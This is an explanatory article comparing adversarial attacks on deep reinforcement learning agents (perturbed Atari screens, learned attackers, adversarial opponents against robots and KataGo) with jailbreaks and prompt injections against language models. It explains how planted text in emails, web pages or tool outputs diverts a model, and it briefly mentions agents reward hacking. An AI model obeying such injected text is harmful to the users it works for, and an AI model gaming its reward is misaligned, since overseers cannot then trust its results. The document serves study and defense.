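# Adversarial robustness of deep reinforcement learning agents, compared with that of language models

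## Agents, language models and what an attacker can change

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to make decisions. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its network to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. The method has produced agents that beat the best human players at Go, and engineers are trying it on robots, cars and power grids. In 2017 Behzadan and Munir, and then Huang and colleagues, showed that these agents share a known weakness of image classifiers: tiny, deliberate changes to the input can make them act badly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys the many attacks that followed. Adversarial robustness is how well an agent keeps doing its task while someone tries to make it fail.

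Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fail under attack too. A carefully worded prompt can get a model to give help that its developer has forbidden, and a sentence hidden in a web page can divert it from its user's task. Language models and deep reinforcement learning agents are both neural networks, and reinforcement learning is now used in training both. It is harder to say whether they fail for the same reasons, and the answer depends on exactly what an agent is and what the attacker can change.

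### Learning from reward

Textbooks describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the environment's possible states, the agent's possible actions, a reward at every step, and the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as a first example. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The dynamics are the physics of the room, which the thermostat cannot change, although its actions affect the temperature.

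The rule by which the agent picks an action is its policy. A good policy earns a high return, which is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Real agents rarely receive the state itself. A thermostat receives a sensor reading, a game-playing agent receives pixels, and a car receives camera frames. Schott and colleagues therefore use the partially observable version of the MDP, in which an observation function maps the state to what the agent observes. An attacker can then falsify the observation without changing the state, for example by altering the thermostat's reading but not the room's temperature.

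In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or predicts the returns from which the policy is derived. A policy network takes an observation and outputs a probability for each action. A value network outputs an expected return. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

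Two algorithms and one training scheme appear often in the literature on attacks. A deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind used to train agents to play video games from scratch, learns Q and takes the action with the highest Q-value. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy network directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected while limiting how much each update can change the policy. Self-play trains an agent against copies of itself. AlphaZero used it to reach superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi without learning from human games (Wu, Wang and colleagues, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

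### Why small changes can flip a decision

A simple example is an agent that plays a paddle game. It multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values, all between 0 and 1, by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the score is above zero, the paddle goes up, and if it is below zero, the paddle goes down. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the score for the current screen is +0.5.

Suppose an attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight, each by 0.01, or one hundredth of its range. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but a thousand of them lower it by 1.0, to −0.5, and the paddle goes down.

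In this example, the attack works almost entirely because of the direction of the shifts. If the same shifts of 0.01 had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.03, which is harmless. This is why an agent can perform well under ordinary noise and still fail under an attack of the same size.

An input altered in this way is an adversarial example, and the largest change the attacker may make is the perturbation budget, ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the worst-case shift in the score is ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, an attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to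 99%. That is a large budget, but the digits are close to pure black and white, and people can still read them. A budget of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a much bigger network, gave to one photograph.

A deep network has no single list of weights to read the signs from, so the attacker uses the gradient, which tells how the network's loss J would respond to a small change in each input. Goodfellow and colleagues called the result the fast gradient sign method:

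η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where η is the perturbation, θ the network's weights, x the input and y the right answer. To attack an agent, Schott and colleagues put the policy's action probabilities where the classifier's output used to be, and the formula otherwise stays the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are fragile because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found deep networks markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one, which weakens the explanation. The paddle example therefore shows that having many inputs is enough to make a model fragile, but not why deep networks in particular are so fragile.

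### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

A language model's ordinary output is already a policy, so no separate policy network is needed. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action is the next token, chosen from 32,000 to 128,000 options, and the transition appends that token to the state. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) also defines the reward. Every token earns zero except the one that ends the response, which earns a score for the whole response. Rewards are not discounted, and transitions are deterministic.

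Developers use reinforcement learning late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict huge amounts of web text and then to imitate example answers. Lambert describes two kinds, in recipes running up to 2026. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to score well with it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for example whether a mathematical result is right. Lambert reports that the computing power used for these stages has kept growing fast, and that some developers now train separate specialists with extensive reinforcement learning and distill them into one final model. Kimi K3 has nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 has more than ten.

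Researchers have used PPO to train both chatbots and the agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Even so, a chatbot is only loosely like a game-playing agent whose game is conversation.

For one thing, the typical game agent starts from random weights, and nearly everything it can do came from reward. A language model arrives at this stage with most of its abilities in place, and developers deliberately stop the training from moving it far. They maximize

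E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, and the KL term measures how far the policy π has drifted from the model it started as, π_ref. The larger β is, the shorter the leash. When a finished language model turns out to have a weakness, then, the cause may lie in the web text, in the imitated answers or in the reward. Calling it a failure of reinforcement learning needs separate evidence.

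The episodes differ too. Lambert points out that in the standard setup the model's answer does not determine the next prompt, so there is no long chain of states as there is in a game. *CPGD* (2025) describes two formulations that researchers use, one treating each token as an action and the other treating the whole response as a single action that ends the episode. Under the second, a chatbot is barely a sequential decision-maker, and an attack on it is more like an attack on a classifier than one on a game-playing agent.

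Models that search the web, write code and run it resemble deep reinforcement learning agents much more closely. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes how developers now train research and coding agents end to end over many turns. Each action then changes what the model has to deal with next. These agents also have a problem familiar from games called reward hacking, in which the agent finds a way to collect reward without doing the job.

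The remaining difference, which matters most for robustness, is that the text is the state in the token-by-token description of a language model. When an attacker perturbs a game agent's pixels, the game has not changed, so the best move is still the same, and switching to a worse one is an error. When someone rewrites a prompt, the model faces a new request, which may call for a different answer.

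### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to break its developer's rules. The user is the attacker, and the developer's rules are the target.

A prompt injection is text planted in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from its user's task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party to the conversation between the user and the AI, and compares the attack to phishing. The victim is usually the user. Some authors also use the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where the attacker types the text into the prompt, which overlaps with jailbreaking.

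Injection exploits the way models receive text. Lambert describes how software labels the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies by role, then joins them into a single sequence of tokens with special markers at the boundaries. A fetched web page ends up in the same sequence. Training teaches the model to treat some parts of the sequence as instructions and others only as information, but the network has no hard barrier to enforce that distinction.

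An agent trained on a video game does not have this weakness, because training fixed its goal and it does not take instructions through its input. An attacker can make it misjudge the situation but cannot give it a new task in words.

### What the attacker controls, and what the attacker knows

The thermostat illustrates the differences between attacks. Suppose its policy is to switch the heater on below 70°F, and the room is at 65°F. An attacker who changes the observation makes the sensor read 72°F, so the heater stays off. An attacker who changes the action leaves the sensor alone but flips the command from "on" to "off" before it reaches the heater. An attacker who changes the dynamics opens a window, which changes how the room responds to the heater. An opponent is another occupant with an air conditioner, who doesn't tamper with the thermostat and uses only controls available to anyone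 in the room.

Schott and colleagues group altered actions with altered dynamics, because in both cases an action no longer has its usual effect. An altered observation can do harm only by changing what the agent decides, whereas a change to the dynamics, such as an open window that cools the room, has an effect whatever the agent decides. Observation attacks are therefore the cleanest test of the network itself.

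Schott and colleagues use "adversarial policy" for any attacker that learns its strategy, including a network that generates perturbations. The literature on games uses the term more narrowly, for an opponent that is trained to make one particular victim fail and uses only moves that any player may make. The narrower sense is the useful one for a comparison with language models, because a person who types a jailbreak into a chat window is also making a permitted move.

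An attacker targeting a language model controls text, either in the user's turn or in a document that the model will read on the user's behalf. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists prompt injection under generative AI and evasion, which includes adversarial examples, under predictive AI. Poisoned training data and planted backdoors are a different problem, since they corrupt an agent before it is finished.

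Attackers also differ in how much they know about the victim:

- **White-box access** means having the weights and gradients. The fast gradient sign method then costs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Anyone who downloads an open-weight language model has this access.
- **Gray-box access** means being able to query the network and read the numbers it puts out, without seeing inside. The attacker can estimate the gradient by trying many slightly different inputs, which by Schott and colleagues' rough count takes hundreds to thousands of queries.
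- **Black-box access** means having only the victim's outputs or actions. A player across the board is in this position, and so is the ordinary user of a commercial chatbot.

These labels vary between papers. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call an attack gray-box when the attacker has partial knowledge of the victim's design, while Schott and colleagues distinguish only white-box from black-box. Readers therefore need to know what access the testers had to interpret a robustness figure.

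Adversarial robustness means little without a limit on what the attacker can change. For pixels, ε limits the size of the change, if somewhat crudely. Text has no obvious equivalent, since adding the word "not" can reverse a request, and a jailbreak can run to several pages. The practical limit is on which part of the text the attacker can write.

Attacks are also easier to score in games, because the environment supplies the return and the tester can read off how much of it the victim lost. For a jailbreak, someone has to judge whether the answer was really harmful, which is difficult. Injections are often simpler to score, because a tester can check whether the agent sent the email specified in the planted text. Testers can seldom measure lost return even for language models that were trained on a reward. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that a released research agent typically comes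 without a re-runnable specification of its reward, so outsiders cannot compute how much return an attack removed.

| | Game-playing or control agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Input changed** | Pixels or sensor readings; against an opponent, the positions that its legal moves bring about | The user's prompt (jailbreak); a web page, email or other material the model reads (prompt injection) |
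| **Limit on the change** | ε for each input value; for an opponent, the rules of the game | No natural ε; the part of the text the attacker can write, and its length |
| **Attacker's goal** | A lower return, a particular wrong action, or a won game | Help that the developer forbids, or an action that the user never asked for |
| **Measure of success** | Return lost, or the opponent's win rate | Attack success rate, which rests on a judge for jailbreaks and often on a direct check for injections |
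| **Is a correct answer defined?** | Largely: a perturbed observation leaves the best action as it was, and the rules decide who won | For checkable tasks and many injections, yes; for harmful requests it depends on the developer's rules and on someone's judgment |

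## Attacks that change what an agent observes

The simplest way to attack a trained agent is to alter the images its network receives without changing the game itself. Researchers tried this first, partly because they already had the tools. An Atari agent maps a screen image to one of at most 18 joystick actions, much as an image classifier maps an image to a label, and the fast gradient sign method had worked against image classifiers since 2014.

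### The first attacks on Atari agents

The fast gradient sign method needs a right answer to push the network away from, and nobody labels the frames of a video game with the right action. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, got around this by assuming that a trained agent usually plays well. They treated the action that the agent already preferred as the right answer, so that the loss in the method's formula became

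J = −log π(a* | x)

where π(a* | x) is the probability that the policy gives to its preferred action a* on observing x. Raising J makes that action less likely.

A very small change to the screen almost never alters which action has the highest Q-value in a DQN, so the gradient of the agent's action choice is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities to compute the attack, without changing the agent.

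"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" (Huang et al., 2017) attacked agents that played Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The agents were trained with DQN, TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) or A3C, which trains a policy network and a value network together. Each agent received the last four frames in grayscale at 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. In many cases a budget of ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Every algorithm produced vulnerable agents, and those trained with DQN were the most vulnerable.

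An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so a perturbation of 0.001 disappears when someone saves the frame in that format. This makes the result more striking but less relevant to security, because the attacker has to change the numbers inside the agent's software, after the screen has been converted to decimals. Someone with that much access could probably do more harm more easily, so the experiment is better evidence about the network than about any likely attack.

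Huang and colleagues also tested attacks that concentrate the same total change in a few pixels instead of spreading it over all of them, and these did the most damage. In one Pong frame, the best perturbation of this kind added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent lost the point. A person could see that change and might well have moved the paddle the same way.

### Choosing the moment and the destination

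Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame, as if each were a separate photograph to misclassify. But in Pong it makes no difference what the paddle does while the ball is on the far side of the screen. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the agent's own output to find the frames that matter:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

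If the agent gives "up" a probability of 0.90 and "down" 0.02, c is 0.88, and a wrong move will probably lose a point. If all the probabilities are about equal, c is near zero and an attack would achieve little. The attacker perturbs the frame only when c reaches a chosen threshold, and then pushes the agent toward the action to which it gives the lowest probability. Lin and colleagues tried this on five Atari games with ε = 0.007. Attacking 25% of the frames did as much damage on average as attacking all of them. Like Huang and colleagues, they found DQN agents less robust than A3C agents in most games. Pong was the exception, although it was one of the clearest cases in Huang and colleagues' results.

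Their other tactic, which they called the enchanting attack, steers the agent to a state that the attacker has picked. It works as follows:

1. A separate network, trained on video of the game, predicts what the screen will look like after any given sequence of actions.
2. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted endings come closest to the target, samples new sequences that resemble those, and repeats.
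3. The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. The game moves on one step, and the attacker plans again from wherever the agent now is.

For targets up to 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video predictions were poor. The targets were screens the game had reached after a run of random actions, so they were known to be reachable and were not especially bad for the agent. The experiment did not test the harder question of whether an attacker could steer an agent into a particular disaster.

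### The state-adversarial decision process

Both tactics rest on rules of thumb, and neither shows how badly an agent could do in the worst case. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized that question in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They extended an ordinary Markov decision process with a set B(s) for every state s, which contains all the observations the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. For pixels, B(s) is usually every image within ε of the real one.

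At each step the attacker picks an observation ν(s) from B(s), and the agent chooses its action from π(a | ν(s)). The environment then moves on from s, the agent's true state. The attacker knows the policy and picks the observation that lowers the agent's return most. With ordinary sensor noise, which a partially observable decision process models, each false observation has a fixed probability.

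Suppose the policy is fixed. Its value under the strongest attacker, written Ṽ, satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over s̃ ∈ B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)]

The bracket contains the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′. The sums average this over the actions the agent might take on seeing s̃ and the states that might follow. Taking the minimum selects the most damaging s̃. The rewards and transitions p depend on the true s, and s̃ appears only in the policy.

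One can compute Ṽ by starting with any guess, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Zhang and colleagues proved that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the process always converges to Ṽ. For a small problem, it is therefore easy to find out how badly a given policy can do, but it is harder to find a policy that does well.

### A three-state example

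Their example has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from S₁ to S₂, from S₂ to S₃, and from S₃ back to S₁. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving in S₁ or staying in S₂ or S₃, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Without an attacker, the agent's best policy is to move in S₁ and stay in S₂ or S₃, which earns 100 from any starting state.

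An attacker that can show the agent any of the three states at any time can make every action wrong. When the agent is in S₁, the attacker shows it S₂, so the agent stays and earns nothing. When the agent is in S₂ or S₃, the attacker shows it S₁, so the agent moves and again earns nothing. The return is therefore exactly 0.

An agent that chooses its action by flipping a coin does better. Its behavior doesn't depend on what it observes, so it picks the rewarded action half the time whatever the attacker shows it, and earns 50.

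| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

*Return under the strongest attacker*

Six of the eight deterministic policies stay on some observations and move on others, so the attacker can always show an observation that triggers the wrong action and keep their return at 0. Of the other two, one always stays and one always moves, and each does worse than the coin flip from at least one starting state. This proves that deterministic policies may not be enough when an attacker can change observations, although they always are in an ordinary decision process.

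Randomizing does not fully solve the problem either. An agent can match the 100 that "always stay" earns from S₂ and S₃ only if it stays with certainty whatever it observes, because the attacker can show it anything. But then it earns 0 from S₁, where the coin flip earns 50. So no policy is best from all three states, and in that sense no optimal policy exists. Some policies still do better than the coin flip from every state. For example, an agent that ignores its observations and stays with probability 0.9 earns about 61, 66 and 63.

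The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, for two reasons. The first is that its standard is very demanding, since a single policy must be best from every state. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) replaces this standard with the highest worst-case return averaged over the possible starting states, and proves that a policy meeting the new standard always exists, even with several agents. For example, if each of the three states is an equally likely start, "always stay" averages 67, which is higher than the coin flip's average.

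The other reason is that the attacker in the example can hide the information the agent needs, by showing it S₂ when it is in S₁. A perturbation of 0.001 to a Pong screen leaves the ball plainly visible. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) accordingly assumes that the true state and the perturbed observation call for the same best action. Under that assumption, an optimal robust policy exists, is deterministic, and is the same policy that is optimal without an attacker. So when a Pong agent's performance collapses at ε = 0.001, the likely cause is that its network has learned a poor approximation to a policy that would have been robust.

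### How much a shift in behavior can cost

Zhang and colleagues also limited the damage that the strongest attacker can do to a given policy:

maxₛ [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · maxₛ max over s̃ ∈ B(s) of D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | s̃))

α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|

The left side is the largest loss of value from any state, where V is the value without an attacker. D_TV is the total variation distance between the agent's action distributions under the true state and under the false observation. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no action in common. The two maxima are taken over states and perturbations, so the bound uses the pair that changes the agent's behavior most. The constant α depends on the discount factor and the largest possible reward, but not on the policy.

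So an agent whose behavior barely changes within B(s) cannot lose much. The coin-flipping agent has a distance of 0 and loses nothing. But the guarantee is generally very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while the agent can never lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below about 0.005, which means that no permitted perturbation may shift more than half a percent of the probability from some actions to others. For a deterministic agent such as a DQN, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useless if a perturbation can change the agent's action in even one state. The bound has still been useful in practice because it provides a quantity that training can reduce, and several defenses do so.

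### Learning the strongest attack

Trying every perturbation in every state works for three states but not for a robot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, largely the same group, built a practical attack on a fact from their earlier paper. Once the victim's policy is frozen, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The attacker then faces an ordinary Markov decision process of its own:

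- its state is the true state s;
- its action is the false observation that it shows the victim, chosen from B(s);
- its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed.

Every such process has an optimal policy, and that policy is the strongest attack. An attacker can search for it with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train a network that outputs a perturbation, which they clipped to the budget. The method, which later papers call SA-RL, doesn't require the victim's gradients. The attacker only has to run the victim many times and record the rewards.

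The learned attacker, which plans ahead, was tested on simulated robots that earn reward by moving forward. A four-legged robot called Ant normally earned 5,687. Random noise of the same size as the attacker's perturbations reduced this to 5,261. The strongest earlier attack, which used a learned value function to choose perturbations, reduced it to 268, meaning that Ant more or less stopped. The learned attacker made Ant walk backward, which reduced its reward to −872. It also reduced the reward of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, from 7,117 to −660.

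Zhang and colleagues also trained an agent on a small grid with a goal and some traps, using a lookup table instead of a neural network. Although the table had no approximation errors, an attacker that could shift the agent's apparent position by one cell kept driving it into a trap. A better network cannot fix this kind of weakness, because the true and false positions require different moves, but memory can. A controller with eight internal states, which keeps track of what it has observed and done, got close to the full reward against the same attacker.

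On Atari, SA-RL hardly worked. The attacker's action there is a whole image, so it has to learn to choose 28,224 numbers at once. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, pointed out that almost all of this choice is unnecessary. A false observation can only hurt through the action it causes, and an Atari agent has 18 actions at most. Their attack, PA-AD, therefore divides the work. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, looks at the true state and decides which action would be bad for the victim in the long run. An "actor", which needs no training, uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation within the budget that produces this action. For a deterministic victim and a chosen bad action â, it looks for the s̃ in B(s) that maximizes

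π(â | s̃) − max over a ≠ â of π(a | s̃)

which is the lead of the bad action over its nearest rival. When the victim acts at random, the director chooses a direction in which to shift its action probabilities, and the actor pushes them as far that way as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that a perfect director and a perfect actor would together produce the strongest possible attack. Real ones only come close.

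The best example is Pong, where scores run from 21 (winning every point) to −21 (losing every point). With ε = 0.0002, about a twentieth of one 8-bit brightness step, Sun and colleagues got these average results against a DQN agent:

| Attack on the Pong agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Random noise | 21 |
| SA-RL | 20 |
| Making the preferred action less likely, as Huang and colleagues did | −10 |
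| PA-AD | −21 |

In RoadRunner, the same kind of agent fell from 46,278 points to 0. The gain over simpler attacks was smaller in Seaquest, where PA-AD left a DQN agent with 2,304 points and a refined version of Huang and colleagues' attack left it with 2,337. On the simulated robots, PA-AD reduced Ant's score to −2,580, far below SA-RL's result, but SA-RL was the stronger attack on HalfCheetah. PA-AD also requires white-box access, which SA-RL does not. A learned attacker's performance depends heavily on its tuning, so a small drop in the agent's score may only mean that the search for an attack was poor.

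### Agents with a world model

The attacked agents described so far map observations more or less directly to actions. Many newer agents for robot control have a world model, a network that predicts how the surroundings will develop. The best-known family is Dreamer. A Dreamer agent compresses each camera image into a compact internal state, called a latent state, which it updates at each step. An actor uses the latent state to choose actions, and a critic uses it to estimate value. During training, the agent practices on futures that the world model generates.

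A perturbed image can therefore do harm at several points. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to compare them, using four Dreamer-style agents and 20 simulated tasks. Half the tasks come from Meta-World, where a robot arm does things such as pressing buttons and sliding plates, and half come from the DeepMind Control Suite, which tests balancing, walking and reaching. The attacker always had white-box access and could alter only the image, but the attacks differed in which internal quantity they were meant to disturb. The score averages performance over a range of budgets, and a score of 1 would mean a perfect result at every budget.

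| Target of the attack | Aim of the perturbation | Strongest attack in | Score of the most robust agent, DeepMind tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Lower the critic's estimate | 32 of 80 cases | 0.350 |
| Policy entropy | Make the choice of action more random | 28 | 0.381 |
| Policy divergence | Move the action distribution away from the normal one | 12 | 0.351 |
| Latent drift | Move the latent state away from the normal one | 4 | 0.391 |
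| Dynamics consistency | Widen the gap between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the image | 4 | 0.421 |
| Random noise, for comparison | None | – | 0.819 |

According to the abstract, attacks on the latent state and the dynamics "can be as damaging" as attacks on the policy. The averages give this some support, since those for all five targets are within about 0.07 of each other and far below the average for random noise. But the two targets specific to world models were the strongest in only 8 of the 80 combinations of four agents and 20 tasks. In most cases the most effective target was the critic or the actor, which agents without a world model often have too.

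The attacks took place after training, when the critic no longer guides the actor's learning, and a Dreamer actor does not normally use the critic to choose actions. The value attack most likely succeeded because the actor and critic share the latent state, so altering an image to lower the critic's estimate also changes the actor's input. If so, the count shows which quantity is a good target for the attacker, but not which part of the agent failed.

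Zhang and colleagues also varied the timing on four of the tasks. With the value attack on every frame, the same agent scored 0.442. Attacking only the first half of the episode gave 0.678, and attacking only the second half gave 0.737. They take this as a sign that early errors persist in the latent state. But the difference may also arise because a walking robot that falls early loses reward for more of the episode, whether or not it has a memory. When the attacks were scattered, the score was 0.678 with every second frame attacked, 0.890 with every fourth and 0.940 with every sixth. These results suggest that the latent state recovers fairly quickly, after a few clean frames. Lin and colleagues did full damage by attacking a quarter of the frames, but they chose those frames by how much was at stake, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a fixed schedule. The agents and tasks also differ,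 so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The same attack on text

Whereas an error in labeling one photograph does not affect the next, perturbations to an agent's observations compound along its path, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, because each wrong action changes the situation the agent faces next.

Language models share this property, since each token depends on all the text before it. *SafeThinker* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a search for an opening text that makes the harmful continuation likely, and concludes that a defense has to hold throughout the answer, not just at its start. For longer conversations, *Robust Critics* (2026) defines the state as the whole history, so each new state is the old one followed by the model's reply and the other party's response.

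In one respect, errors last longer in language models than in game-playing agents. Each new frame of a video game replaces the old one, and the Dreamer agents recovered after a few clean frames. A planted sentence stays in the language model's history, and the model reads it again at every later step unless the software removes it. A single prompt injection is therefore more like an attack on every frame from then on than an attack on one frame.

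Prompt injection fits the state-adversarial framework well. In the formal setting of *RAISED* (2026), the world has a true state, such as the contents of a mailbox, which the model observes through the output of its tools. The attacker inserts a chosen string into a tool's output at a chosen turn and position, without changing the mailbox or the user's request. This is an observation attack, and it works by the same mechanism as a false thermostat reading, at least at the level of the decision process.

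That definition has no ε, so it doesn't limit the string's length or content. B(s) is then the set of all outputs with any string inserted, and the bound on lost value depends on the member of this set that changes the model's behavior most. If even one string makes the model send the wrong email, the distance is close to 1 and the bound is useless. An attacker who can write anything can also recreate the problem in the three-state example. A good model could learn to ignore a planted command, but a planted lie, such as a forged note that a meeting has moved, may look exactly like a true one. The model then can't determine the right action from the text alone.

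Jailbreaks fit the framework badly because the prompt the model receives is the true one, so the attacker has nothing to falsify. They resemble a perturbed Atari screen mostly in their outcome. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) nevertheless applies the theory to conversations, and infers from the lack of an optimal policy that "static guardrails cannot guarantee robustness". That does not follow, because the theorem shows only that some problems have no memoryless policy that is best from every state. The coin flip is a static policy and loses nothing to the attacker, though it isn't very useful. A language model is also not memoryless, since it conditions on the whole conversation.

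Even for images, a small ε is only a convenient way to ensure that the picture still means the same thing. Staying within an ε limit has lately become less useful to attackers. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that defenses which clean up the input with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, can blunt ε-bounded attacks even when ε is large. The paper instead uses a diffusion model to create the attack, and the altered scenes can exceed the ε limit. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), which trains agents for the ε-bounded setting, explicitly excludes such scenes from its threat model. Without the limit, someone has to judge whether an altered scene still calls for the same action, just as someone has to judge whether a reworded prompt still means the same thing.

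## Opponents trained to defeat one particular agent

An attacker normally needs access to an agent's camera feed or software to alter what it observes. In a two-player game, an opponent can do this just by moving, because much of what each player observes is the other player. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to do this to one particular victim, using only moves that the game allows.

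### Winning without standing up

The victims were simulated robots that had learned to compete through 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps of self-play. In one game, a two-legged runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. In others, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper, or two sumo wrestlers each try to stay standing longer.

Gleave and colleagues froze the victim's network and trained an opponent against it with PPO, much as Zhang and colleagues later did to learn observation attacks. Gleave's opponent had only black-box access to the victim and received a reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. It trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many as the victim.

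The adversarial blocker stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up, but dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched. The sumo attacker couldn't use this trick, because a wrestler who falls first loses. It learned to kneel in the center of the ring instead, and one of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won.

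To find out whether the runner lost because of what it saw, Gleave and colleagues replaced its readings of the opponent's position with a constant:

| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a runner that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but almost never lost to the adversarial one. The attack therefore works through the victim's observations, as the perturbed Atari screens did, but here the observations are accurate. The opponent is lying on the ground, and the runner should run past it.

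Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar behavior would confuse these robots by using opponents that moved at random or not at all. These opponents won less than 1% of the sumo and blocking games but 30% to 50% of the penalty games, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the attack's success in the penalty game.

The attack did poorly in a version of sumo with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suspect this is because the attacker controlled only 15 of the victim's inputs, compared with 24 in the two-legged version. This would fit the paddle example, in which many small changes add up. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't show whether the number of inputs matters.

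More training helped the runner only against the attacker it trained with, whose win rate fell to about 10%. A new attacker, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first one had, by lying down where the runner would trip over it.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

These robots were far from expert at their games, so the problem might disappear as agents get better. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

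KataGo's network takes a position and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the chance of winning. When KataGo plays straight from the move probabilities, it is about as good as a top-100 European player. It can also first run a tree search, which uses both outputs to explore promising continuations. The number of visits is how many positions the search examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond about 128 visits, and their main tests with search used 4,096.

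The attacker had gray-box access to KataGo's network, which anyone with a copy of the program can get. Training followed AlphaZero's method, except that the attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own turns because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

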